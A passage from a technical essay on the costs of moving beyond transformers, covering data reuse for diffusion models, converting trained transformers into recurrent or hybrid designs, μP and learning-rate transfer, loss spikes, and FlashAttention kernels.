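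Diffusion models seem to tolerate much more repetition than left-to-right models. They learn to fill in blanks, which are in different places on each pass, so a repeated sentence still provides a new exercise. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained billion-parameter models of both kinds on 96 billion tokens in total, but varied how many of those were unique. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion. When unique text was plentiful, the left-to-right models did better, because they learn faster from each pass. In the same study, both kinds of model benefited substantially from higher-quality text.

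Others doubt that diffusion itself deserves the credit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to the random blanks, and reports that left-to-right models do as well or better with suitable regularization, which means measures that discourage memorizing. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, looked at one such measure, weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Earlier comparisons had used a value of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues tuned it for left-to-right models and then used the same value for diffusion. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

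| Model | Weight decay of 0.1 | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's advantage disappears, but diffusion isn't really behind, because its figure is an upper bound on its true loss and might improve further with weight decay tuned for it.

Blanking out tokens can also help left-to-right models. Xu and colleagues added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token from text with some tokens blanked out, and estimate that it helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. At 1.4 billion parameters, the added task lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 and raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 10.2 points. The loss is better evidence than the BoolQ score. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ from their own tests because models tend to switch between mostly answering yes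 and mostly answering no.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several such changes on a 150-million-parameter model trained on 75 million tokens. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones worked better than blanking them out. The best combination also included training on reversed text and reduced the lowest loss from 4.015 to 3.805.

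These replies make it unlikely that anyone would need a diffusion model just to get more out of limited text. But their experiments were small. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million unique tokens, while the largest run by Ni and colleagues made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code. Nobody knows whether well-tuned weight decay would close the gap at that larger scale.

Developers of a new architecture may need to change how often they repeat their best text. The Olmo team allowed up to seven copies. If a diffusion model could use 50, its developers might discard much more of the low-quality text and repeat the rest. They could still use the same collection and quality scores.

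### How much the existing data is worth

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but is far more capable. He attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets with more text relevant to the skills that people test, much of it written by other models. He also notes that AI companies pay experts large sums to write questions and worked answers.

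Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence. To help fill the gap, he proposes training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 one on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. Patel and Han make a similar comparison in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. Their models range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and their datasets start with OpenWebText, a collection of only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to.

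Epoch AI adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and that better data can explain this more easily than architectural changes that need scale. But Epoch isn't sure that data explains all of the improvement, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

If Millidge is right, a model with a changed sequence layer could benefit from most of the progress of recent years as soon as someone trains it. That makes a sudden rise more plausible, because data, one of the most valuable inputs, would need little rebuilding. The advantage would go mainly to companies that already own good data. A small laboratory with a better architecture could use the public collections, but not the private ones that experts wrote for its competitors.

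Millidge thinks the need for so many expert examples shows that today's models lack some core ability to learn, and he doubts that covering every skill with such examples would suddenly lead to superintelligence. His argument is about today's methods, though, and an architecture with the missing ability might not need the examples.

### Systems that learn from something else

Text collections help less when a system learns mainly from its own actions. AlphaZero, for example, learned by playing against itself and needed no human games. A more general system of this kind could use text descriptions of its tasks, but it would still need environments to act in and ways to tell whether it had succeeded.

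Models that learn from video to predict how the physical world behaves would need different collections. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. Developers of such models can reuse general methods, such as removing duplicates and testing mixtures on small models, but text filters, tokenizers and mixture weights are of little use for the video itself.

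The brain-like system that Byrnes expects would still use text, since people learn a great deal by reading, but it would read to find things out rather than to imitate. Mixture weights would presumably matter much less, since the system could look for what it needed. It might also use information that current pipelines discard. Text extraction removes much of what surrounds an article, and deduplication removes the record of how many copies existed. A reader judging whether a claim is true often wants to know who published it, when, and how widely it spread. Developers could recover much of this information from the original crawls, which are public.

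## Converting trained transformers into other architectures

Developers can reuse a trained transformer, as well as its training data, when they build a new architecture. They copy most of the transformer's weights into the new design, then train the new parts to behave like the ones they replace. This training takes at most a few percent of the tokens used to train the original. The converted model usually scores close to the original on short questions, but does much worse on long texts unless it keeps some attention.

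### What the new model can copy

Each transformer block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer that processes each token separately. A new sequence layer replaces only the attention, so the converted model can reuse the feed-forward layers and the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the tokens in the vocabulary.

Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) suggest in *RADLADS* that most of a model's factual knowledge is in these copied parts. When they started the replacement layers from random weights and copied only the rest, the result was consistently worse but still surprisingly good.

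The replacement layers can usually start from the transformer's weights too. Attention computes its queries, keys and values by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Mamba in the Llama* that linear attention also uses queries, keys and values, so it can reuse those matrices. Mamba has equivalents of all three under other names, so Wang and colleagues copied the matrices into it and added only the weights that control how the state changes over time.

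This is only a starting point, because linear attention drops the exponential that makes attention selective. Suppose one earlier token matches the query with a score of 6, and 100 others have a score of 1. The matching token gets 60% of the total weight with the exponential, but only 6% without it. Wang and colleagues report poor results from the substitution alone, so they also enlarged the state and trained the new layers.

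### Matching the original in stages

*Transformers to SSMs* (Bick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOHAWK, a three-stage method in which the original model is the teacher and the converted one is the student.

The first stage compares how the layers mix tokens. An attention layer is equivalent to a matrix $M$ whose entries give the weight of each earlier token in each output, and a state-space layer can take the same form. For an input $u$, training minimizes

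$$\lVert M_{\text{teacher}}(u) - M_{\text{student}}(u) \rVert_F$$

which is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. The second stage compares the outputs of the whole attention block $A$ and its replacement $N$:

$$\lVert A(u) - N(u) \rVert_2$$

In both stages $u$ comes from the teacher's previous layer, so all the new layers can train at the same time. The third stage copies the remaining weights and trains the student as a whole to give the same probabilities as the teacher for every possible next token $w$:

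$$\sum_w p_{\text{teacher}}(w)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{p_{\text{student}}(w)}$$

Goldstein and colleagues add ordinary next-token training on texts of 16,384 tokens. They drop the teacher at this point, partly because holding two models in memory leaves less room for long texts.

Researchers disagree about which steps matter. Bick and colleagues found that all three stages helped. Goldstein and colleagues saw no benefit from matching the mixing matrices first, but when they skipped the layer-output stage, the student never caught up, even with longer training. Wang and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers throughout, while Goldstein and colleagues found that freezing them in the whole-model stage did significant damage. Goldstein's group suspects that the feed-forward layers have to adapt a little to the new layers.

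The choice of training text also matters. *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025) describes converting 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models using 8 billion tokens of mathematics, and reports that the choice of text significantly affected what the students could do. Goldstein and colleagues got good results with the DCLM web collection, but a student converted from a reasoning model fell into repetitive loops until they replaced 10% of the text with worked reasoning. With some other datasets, the student's output contained more and more adjectives as it went on.

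### Scores before and after

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer conversion than the others. The converted model keeps attention in four of its 28 layers, and two of those four can look back only 1,152 tokens. In the table, the MMLU scores for the two 2024 methods come from Goldstein and colleagues' comparison. The shares are based on assumed totals of about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5.

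| Conversion | Original model | Attention kept | Training tokens | Share of original tokens | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Phi-1.5, 1.3B | None | 3 billion | 2% | 41.8 | 24.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | A quarter of layers | 20 billion | 0.1% | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B | None | Up to 0.7 billion | 0.004% | 71.7 | 68.2 |
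| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 72B | None | Up to 0.7 billion | 0.004% | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 4 of 28 layers | 400 billion | 2% | 59.5 | 60.8 |

The student appears to fail the test in the first row, where guessing would score 25, but it averaged 65.1% on five tests of common sense and basic science, against its teacher's 67.2%. A version with four attention layers and 20 Mamba layers averaged 66.0% on those five tests. Gu and colleagues think the first-row score may be lower because multiple-choice exams depend heavily on attention's ability to match an answer with its option, so a model may have learned the answer and still output the wrong letter.

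Keeping more attention helps. Wang and colleagues' Llama conversion scores 45.2 on MMLU with no attention, 50.8 when an eighth of the layers keep it, 53.7 with a quarter and 55.7 with half. But the method matters too. Goldstein and colleagues measure how much of the teacher's advantage over guessing survives, using

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{chance}}{\text{teacher} - \text{chance}}$$

Their 7-billion-parameter student keeps 92% of it without any attention, while the Llama conversion keeps 79% even with half of its attention. They attribute their results to a combination of choices, including a more expressive recurrent layer, copied attention weights and carefully tuned learning rates.

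However, short tests don't show how much ability a model loses in conversion. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, Goldstein and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student scored 16.5% at 16,384 tokens, against 69.7% for its teacher. After conversion, a similar model's score fell from 85.9% to 61.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 79.9% to 50.0% on a coding test. They also converted Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and tested it on harder mathematics. When they doubled the answer limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the teacher's score rose from 41.4% to 59.9%, but the student's rose only from 25.9% to 27.6%. Since current models rely heavily on long reasoning, this loss matters more than a few points on MMLU.

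Brumby-14B, which also has no attention, did better on mathematics than Qwen3-14B-Base, the model it came from. Manifest AI's model card, *Brumby-14b-base*, reports 88% against Qwen's 84% on GSM8K, but 89% against 94% on the ARC science questions. A second copy of the card, *Brumby 14B Base*, says training took 60 hours on 32 H100s and cost $4,000. The data followed a mixture Nvidia had designed for another model, so the gain in mathematics may come from the data.

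The card compares this cost with about $200,000 for training a model of that size from scratch, but Qwen3-14B itself must have cost far more. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes roughly

$$6 \times (14 \times 10^9) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

arithmetic operations, or about two million H100-hours at 40% utilization. Brumby used 1,920, around a thousandth as many. Conversion is cheap mainly because someone else has already paid for the pretraining.

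### Finding the attention layers worth keeping

If a model can keep only two full attention layers out of 28, there are 378 ways to choose them. Training a separate model for each would take a lot of compute, so Gu and colleagues built a single network that contains both full attention and its replacement at every layer. At each training step, they chose a combination at random and trained it to match the original model's internal outputs. They could then test any combination without training it separately. To find a good one, they used beam search, which extends only the most promising partial choices.

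The search showed that a given skill depends mostly on a few layers. Two or three were particularly important for retrieval, which means finding information in a text, and two for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, though not necessarily the same ones. The smaller Jet-Nemotron therefore keeps full attention in layers 15 and 20 for retrieval, and short-range attention in layers 21 and 22 for multiple-choice questions. Choosing layers this way gave clearly better MMLU scores than spacing them evenly.

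Gu and colleagues then compared several linear-attention designs, added a new one of their own and adjusted its dimensions to suit the hardware. The searches took 10,168 H100-hours and the final training took 8,160, or about 24 days in total on their 32 GPUs. At the $2 per hour used for Olmo 3, the total would cost around $37,000.

With two full attention layers, Jet-Nemotron averaged 41.1 on a set of long-text tests, slightly above the original Qwen's 39.1. It is also the clearest case of a student outperforming its teacher, probably because it learned from its teacher for only the first 50 billion training tokens. The other 350 billion included extra mathematics and code. When Gu and colleagues continued training the original Qwen on the same second-stage data, Jet-Nemotron still led by 2.9 points on MMLU and 2.6 in mathematics.

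A student trained only to imitate its teacher seems to perform about as well as the teacher or worse, and a stronger teacher may not help much. When Goldstein and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with a 72-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 66.7 on MMLU, slightly below the 68.2 it reached with a teacher its own size.

Nobody knows how well the layer search works in much larger models. Scholak, whose team also builds hybrids, notes in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that the published results stop at 4 billion parameters, while MiniMax builds models of 230 billion. MiniMax lost long-context ability when it converted a trained model to a form of attention that needs less compute. Scholak doesn't know whether a model that size would need three full attention layers or 20. Even at 4 billion parameters, he counts about 30.5 billion possible arrangements of three full,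 seven short-range and 26 linear layers.

### Converting to diffusion or bytes

A diffusion language model generates text in a different order from a standard language model, but it can still be a transformer, so developers can convert an existing transformer without replacing its layers. They copy all the weights, let each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and continue training the model to fill in blanks in text. Dream 7B, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei released in 2025, started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 580 billion more tokens, about 3% of the number used to train Qwen2.5-7B.

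The LLaDA2.0 team converted left-to-right models with up to 100 billion parameters. It began with blocks of one token, which amounts to writing left to right, and gradually widened the block until it covered the whole text. It then shrank the block so the finished model would run efficiently.

Bolmo is a conversion of Olmo 3's transformer that takes bytes as input instead of tokens. The conversion took less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

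These conversions need far more tokens than Goldstein and colleagues used, but all three still save most of the cost of pretraining.

### Whether a converted model shows what the new design can do

Some advantages appear immediately because they follow from the structure of the computation. A converted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model served 32 simultaneous requests 3.4 times as fast as an ordinary one, with 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Jet-Nemotron generates text about 12 times as fast as the original Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 64,000-token context. Wang and colleagues' hybrid could find a single planted fact in texts 20 times as long as those used to convert it, though this is easier than most RULER tasks.

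A converted model may not gain advantages of the new architecture that have to be learned. Goldstein and colleagues converted Qwen3-8B-Base to Softpick, a form of attention meant to prevent attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention without being useful. The converted model scored 85.7% on GSM8K, against its teacher's 86.1%, but it still had attention sinks, apparently inherited with the original weights. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that a short conversion also gives a model too little time to learn to use components its teacher lacked.

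Dream is more encouraging. Its developers report that it beats Qwen2.5-7B on planning puzzles such as sudoku, where filling in blanks in any order should help. But it was trained on hundreds of times as many tokens as Goldstein and colleagues' student models.

Gu and colleagues propose conversion as a low-compute test for new designs. They accept that the best design for conversion may not be the best to train from scratch, but argue that a design that fails in conversion is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining.

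I doubt this because Goldstein and colleagues got disappointing results from standard RWKV-6, a recurrent design, and had to modify it before it converted well. A normalization step common in recurrent models also made conversion unstable at around 14 billion parameters and above. These designs might have failed Gu and colleagues' test because they were a poor match for a transformer's weights. Slow code can also rule out a design. Gu and colleagues left RWKV-7 out of their training comparison because it ran at about half the speed of Gated DeltaNet, possibly for lack of a good kernel. Yet Goldstein and colleagues got their best 7-billion-parameter MMLU score with a modified version of RWKV-7.

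Conversion also can't show whether a new design learns faster from text, as Olmo Hybrid seemed to. A model converted from Olmo 3 would start after most of the learning had happened.

### How conversion could smooth the arrival of a new design

Conversion makes a sudden rise less likely for changes to the sequence layer. A laboratory can have a useful version of the new design within weeks, for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, before paying for a full training run. This version will probably be about as capable as existing models and cheaper to run on long texts. Engineers can use it to develop serving software and test post-training while the full run is being planned, which shortens the overall schedule. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that people will combine new approaches with existing models.

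The effect is weaker for a design whose main advantage is learning better from scratch. Converted versions might look unremarkable for years, and the gain would appear only when someone trained a large model from scratch. Conversion also requires access to the weights, so a laboratory can convert its own models and those with public weights, but not a competitor's private model.

If a new architecture learns differently, a trained transformer may contain nothing suitable to copy into it. Some test-time training layers are close enough to a recurrent state that a similar conversion might work. But the brain-like system that Byrnes describes has no known counterpart to a transformer's layers, and training it to match a language model's probabilities would bring back the imitation it is supposed to avoid. There is no known way to convert a language model into such a system, so the possibility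 of conversion gives little reason to expect the system to arrive gradually.

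## Finding stable training settings at large scale

A design whose main advantage is learning better from scratch needs a full pretraining run, which requires choosing training settings. Nearly all published settings come from transformers. With the wrong settings, a run can fail outright or finish with results that make a good design look mediocre.

### What a training recipe contains

Falcon Mamba 7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, is a state-space model with no attention. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) describes most of its training recipe.

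| Setting | Falcon Mamba 7B | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Too high a rate makes training unstable, and too low a rate makes it slow |
| Schedule | Rises over the first billion tokens, stays constant, then falls over about the last 10% | A shorter fall gave worse results |
| Optimizer | AdamW | If it adapts too slowly to changes in the gradients, the loss can jump |
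| Batch size | Grows from 128 to 2,048 sequences over the first 50 billion tokens | Small batches make the updates noisy |
| Normalization | Extra steps inside each Mamba layer | Internal values can grow out of control |
| Data per parameter | About 800 tokens | A poor balance between data and model size wastes compute |

A recipe also sets the size of the random starting weights (the initialization) and the numerical precision. The documentation for Mamba's code suggests storing weights as 32-bit numbers if training is unstable, because recurrent layers are sensitive to small errors.

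The settings depend on one another. Zuo and colleagues got a better final loss when they changed the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, a batch 16 times as large needs a learning rate four times as high.

The best learning rate also changes with model size. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, took the best rate for a small model and used it unchanged on a larger one. For the three designs they tried, the final loss was 1.1% to 8.7% higher than with the larger model's own best rate. That may sound minor, but loss falls slowly with compute. One early estimate for transformers has it falling as compute to the power −0.05. On that estimate, the penalty is equivalent to losing a factor of

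$$1.011^{20} \approx 1.2 \quad\text{to}\quad 1.087^{20} \approx 5.3$$

in training compute. A badly chosen learning rate could therefore hide a design that saves 3× in arithmetic.

### Tuning a narrow model to set up a wide one

Trying many learning rates on a full-size model would cost too much. Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed an alternative in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). Their method, maximal update parametrization or μP, adjusts each layer's settings so that the best learning rate for a narrow model is also best for a wide one. It is called "maximal update" because it aims to change every weight matrix as much as possible without making the model's internal values grow out of control.

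In a hidden layer, each output is a sum over $n$ inputs, where $n$ is the width:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

The Adam optimizer, which AdamW modifies slightly, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Every weight therefore changes by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, however large or small its gradient. The changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so they add up:

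$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta\, n\, \overline{|x|}$$

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.0032 and the average input has size 1. Each step then changes the output by about 0.0032 × 256 = 0.82. At width 8,192, the same rate would change it by 26, which would probably ruin the run. The wider model has 32 times as many inputs, so μP divides the rate by 32, to 0.0001, which brings the change back to 0.82.

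The starting weights have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the width. A 32-fold increase in width therefore requires dividing them by only √32, or about 5.7. Biases and similar parameters keep their original learning rate. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) applies these rules and also multiplies weight decay by the increase in width, which keeps the shrinkage per step constant.

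Seo and colleagues estimate that testing seven rates directly on a model of width 1,024 takes 22.3 GPU-hours. Testing them at width 256 and then training the larger model once takes 5.1.

Large runs change more than width, though. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, μP worked poorly in the move from a 12-layer image model to a much deeper one, although the dataset also changed. Longer training also calls for a lower peak learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube-root rule, which would halve the rate for a run eight times as long. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μP helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust the weight decay.

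### Why state-space layers needed their own theory

The calculation for hidden layers treats all the inputs as roughly alike. That isn't true inside a state-space layer. Each channel of a Mamba layer has a small state whose entries fade at different speeds, so that it can hold both recent and older information. In the version that theorists analyse, new input reaches the $j$th entry with a strength of roughly $1/j$. The total squared signal is then proportional to

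$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

Sixteen entries already give 1.58, so adding more hardly increases the signal. The usual rule is based on the signal growing with the number of entries, so it makes the starting weights too small, and the signal per entry shrinks as the state grows.

*On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models* (Vankadara, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that μP's theory covers neither Mamba nor S4, an earlier state-space design, and derived corrected rules. The table shows how μP's rules and the corrected ones change the learning rates when a model is made 32 times as wide and its state stays the same size, following Seo and colleagues' implementation.

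| Weights | Usual μP | Corrected rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward matrices | ÷ 32 | ÷ 32 |
| Matrices that control writing to and reading from the state | ÷ 32 | ÷ 5.7 |
| Speeds at which the state fades | ÷ 32 | × 32 |

The rules differ by a factor of about 1,000 for the last row. In Vankadara and colleagues' tests, the corrected rules made training more stable at high learning rates. *FM4NPP* (2025), which describes a Mamba model for particle physics, uses these rules and reports that the model's internal values stay at the right scale.

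But in the setting most developers use, the usual μP rules worked better. Seo and colleagues tried seven arrangements of attention and Mamba layers at widths from 256 to 1,024. The same base learning rate was best every time under the usual rules, while the best rate shifted under the corrected rules in every arrangement that included Mamba layers. In longer runs at a fixed rate, the corrected rules gave a loss 5.6% to 7.7% higher.

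The likely reason is the optimizer. Vankadara and colleagues derived their rules for plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient barely moves. Seo and colleagues used AdamW, which already evens out the updates, so adding the corrected rules corrects them twice. The rules also assume a state that grows with the model, whereas Seo and colleagues used Mamba's standard code, which has a fixed state size and a simpler update formula. Vankadara and colleagues had already noticed that the best learning rate seemed to transfer under usual μP, though their theory didn't explain why.

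A new kind of layer doesn't always need a new rule, but its developers can't tell from theory alone whether it does. The standard diagnostic, which checks whether internal values stay the same size as the model gets wider, wouldn't have helped either, because on hybrids every rule failed it, including the one that worked. The reliable test was to train models at several widths and compare their best learning rates, which takes little compute. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) does this for three decoder designs, starting from a model with only half a million parameters, and the best rate transferred in all three.

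The usual μP also worked on Nemotron-H, Nvidia's production hybrid, and on a hybrid with a form of linear attention. It didn't work on hybrids trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, under Muon's recommended scaling. Seo and colleagues left out Mamba-3 because its state uses complex numbers, and they know of no version of μP for those. Most of their runs were short, and none of their models had more than about 1.9 billion parameters.

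TII's later Falcon-H1 models, which run attention and Mamba-2 side by side, have up to 34 billion parameters. TII reports that μP let it use largely the same settings for every size from 0.5 billion parameters upward, but it also tuned 35 multipliers that control how strongly different components train. When TII later combined μP with Muon, it made such multipliers learnable.

### Loss spikes

During Falcon Mamba's training, the loss sometimes spiked unpredictably. Higher learning rates made these spikes worse, and Zuo and colleagues found that Mamba is more sensitive to the learning rate than transformers are.

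Their fix was to normalize three quantities inside each layer. $B$ determines what a token writes to the state, $\Delta$ how strongly it writes, and $C$ what the layer reads out. The newest token's contribution to the output is roughly

$$C \cdot (\Delta\, B\, x)$$

If $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ all double, an input's contribution to the layer's output grows eightfold. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which stops its size from drifting upward. Applying RMSNorm to $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ gave a steadier loss than normalizing only the layer's output.

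*Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier hybrid of transformer and Mamba layers. According to Zuo and colleagues, its developers had run into similar instability and settled on similar normalization. The Falcon-H1 team scaled down the component that produces $\Delta$ to stop it from exploding. NVIDIA describes spikes as common in models based on state-space layers.

Transformers have spikes too. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) attributes those in its training run to the model being unusually deep for its width. The team responded by doubling the batch size, and eventually increased it from 2,048 to 32,768. But in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), larger batches made spikes worse. So even for transformers, engineers have no general rule about batch size and have to find out what works for each model.

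Finding the cause can take many experiments. The chemistry model in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), another transformer, had jumps in loss from which it never recovered. Changing the numerical precision made no difference, and more weight decay only delayed the jumps. A much lower learning rate prevented them but left the model with a higher final loss. The team solved the problem by moving the normalization to the start of each layer and making the optimizer adapt faster to changes in gradient size.

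Engineers also can't always prevent further loss spikes by skipping the text that seems to trigger them. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping those batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next spike. Adding learnable scaling to the normalization layers greatly reduced the sudden spikes, but a slower instability could still appear late in long runs.

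Small test models may show none of this instability. In the vision-language experiments, spikes increased with model size when the learning rate and batch size stayed the same. Seo and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence that a much larger hybrid would train stably.

There is less public evidence about diffusion language models. LLaDA's developers cut the 8-billion-parameter model's learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ after 1.2 trillion tokens to keep training stable. The larger LLaDA2.0 models started from trained left-to-right models, so they don't show how stable it is to train a diffusion model of that size from scratch.

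### Settings a new design can keep

An architecture that changes the sequence layer can keep much of the transformer's training recipe. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Nvidia researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention with the same settings as their transformer, and the hybrid did better than the transformer on average across 12 standard tests. The transformer's settings were good enough for the hybrid, though other settings might have worked better.

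TII was more cautious with Falcon-H1. It noted that developers had validated standard practices mainly on transformers, and it rechecked nearly every part of the design and training before the final runs. The new layers also had their own dimensions to choose, including the width of a small filter that mixes neighbouring tokens. The existing GPU code supported only widths of 2 to 4, so the engineers rewrote it to test widths up to 32. They found that the standard width of 4 worked best.

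When only the sequence layer changes, the settings for the feed-forward layers should mostly carry over. So should the settings for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives a full rule for these layers, but applying the ordinary transformer rule to each expert also lets the learning rate transfer. Under both rules, the best rate rises slightly with width.

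Engineers can also keep their monitoring tools, which track the loss and the sizes of gradients and internal values, but they will have to learn what normal values look like in the new layers.

Diffusion models can use the same optimizers and the same method of tuning small models first, but they may need different values. Weight decay, for example, mattered a great deal in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Byte models need settings for the small networks around the main transformer, and H-Net's developers gave those networks higher learning rates than the rest of the model. A model that learns in use has a second learning rate, which controls how much it changes as it reads. Developers would have to check separately whether this rate transfers from narrow models to wide ones.

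### The cost of a fresh sweep

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) gives the details needed to estimate the cost of a sweep. To check that μP worked with Muon and a newer form of attention, the team trained transformers with 0.24, 0.7, 2.27 and 8.02 billion parameters. It tried eight learning rates at each size and trained every model on 1.3 billion tokens. The 32 runs would take about

$$8 \times 6 \times (0.24 + 0.7 + 2.27 + 8.02) \times 10^9 \times (1.3 \times 10^9) \approx 7 \times 10^{20}$$

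arithmetic operations. That is 0.3% of the pretraining compute for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At 40% utilization it comes to about 490 H100-hours, or around $1,000 at $2 an hour. The runs don't depend on one another, and the longest would take under an hour on 64 GPUs.

Finding the best balance between model size and data takes more computation, because the sweep has to cover runs at many scales. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which corrected the rule for transformers in 2022, trained over 400 models. One of its three methods varied model size at each of nine compute levels, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Assuming ten models per level, that method would take about 5 × 10²² operations, or 9% of the compute used for the final Chinchilla run. The same sweep would be 0.05% of a final run of 10²⁶ operations.

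According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the corrected rule gains almost nothing at 10²⁰ operations but a factor of ten or more at the largest scales, so a sweep that stopped at 10²⁰ could miss the difference.

Even so, sweeps are unlikely to delay a new architecture for long, because most of the runs can happen in parallel. Instability in the full-size run is more likely to cause a long delay. Falcon Mamba trained mostly on 256 H100s, and at 40% utilization its training would take about a month, or longer with slower code. If a serious spike appears halfway through such a run and the fix changes the layers, the team may lose two weeks and have to start again. It can't look for the next problem until it has solved this one, so three such failures would add about six weeks.

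The first team to scale up a design bears most of this delay, since later teams can copy its fixes if it publishes them. The brain-like system that Byrnes expects might avoid much of the delay. If the system really needs only about ten H100s, its developers can work at full size from the start, so instabilities won't first appear in an expensive final run.

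## GPU kernels, compilers and inference engines

A GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large matrices. According to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), an H100 can do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory. Multiplying large matrices keeps the arithmetic units busy because each number is used many times after it is fetched, while an operation that uses each number only once leaves the units idle until more data arrives.

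A new architecture needs kernels that arrange its work as large matrix products and keep intermediate results in the small, fast memory on the chip. It also needs an inference engine that can store and reuse whatever state the model computes from earlier text.

### FlashAttention

Attention consists of two large matrix products with an exponential between them. A simple program computes the score of every query against every key, writes the whole table of scores to main memory, and reads it back for each later step. For 32,768 tokens, the table has about 1.07 billion entries, which take up 2.1 GB per attention head at two bytes each. Moving this data takes most of the program's running time.

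FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the full table of attention scores. It loads a block of queries onto the chip, then goes through the keys and values in blocks called tiles. For each tile it computes the scores, adds the weighted values to a running total and discards the scores.

Attention divides by a sum over all the tokens, which isn't known until the last tile. To avoid overflow, programs also subtract the largest score before taking exponentials, and that score isn't known until then either. *AVO* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write kernels, describes the solution, which is to keep a running maximum and a running sum and rescale earlier results whenever a larger score turns up.

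Suppose the first tile has scores of 1 and 2 with values 10 and 20, and the second has scores of 4 and 3 with values 30 and 40.

| Step | Maximum | Sum of weights | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile | 2 | 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 | 3.68 + 20 = 23.68 |
| Rescale by exp(2 − 4) = 0.135 | 4 | 0.185 | 3.20 |
| Add the second tile | 4 | 0.185 + 1 + 0.368 = 1.553 | 3.20 + 30 + 14.72 = 47.92 |

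The output is 47.92 / 1.553 = 30.86, the same result the full formula gives for all four tokens at once. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the method made attention two to three times as fast as PyTorch's standard version, but that the speed depends on the chip's memory sizes and number formats.

Engineers have had to rewrite the kernel as chips changed. A handbook from the software company Modular lists FlashAttention-3, from 2024, at 740 trillion operations per second on an H100. That is 75% of the chip's peak and up to twice the speed of FlashAttention-2. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, roughly doubled the speed of matrix products but left the unit that computes exponentials as it was. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, work out what this means for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with vectors of length 128:

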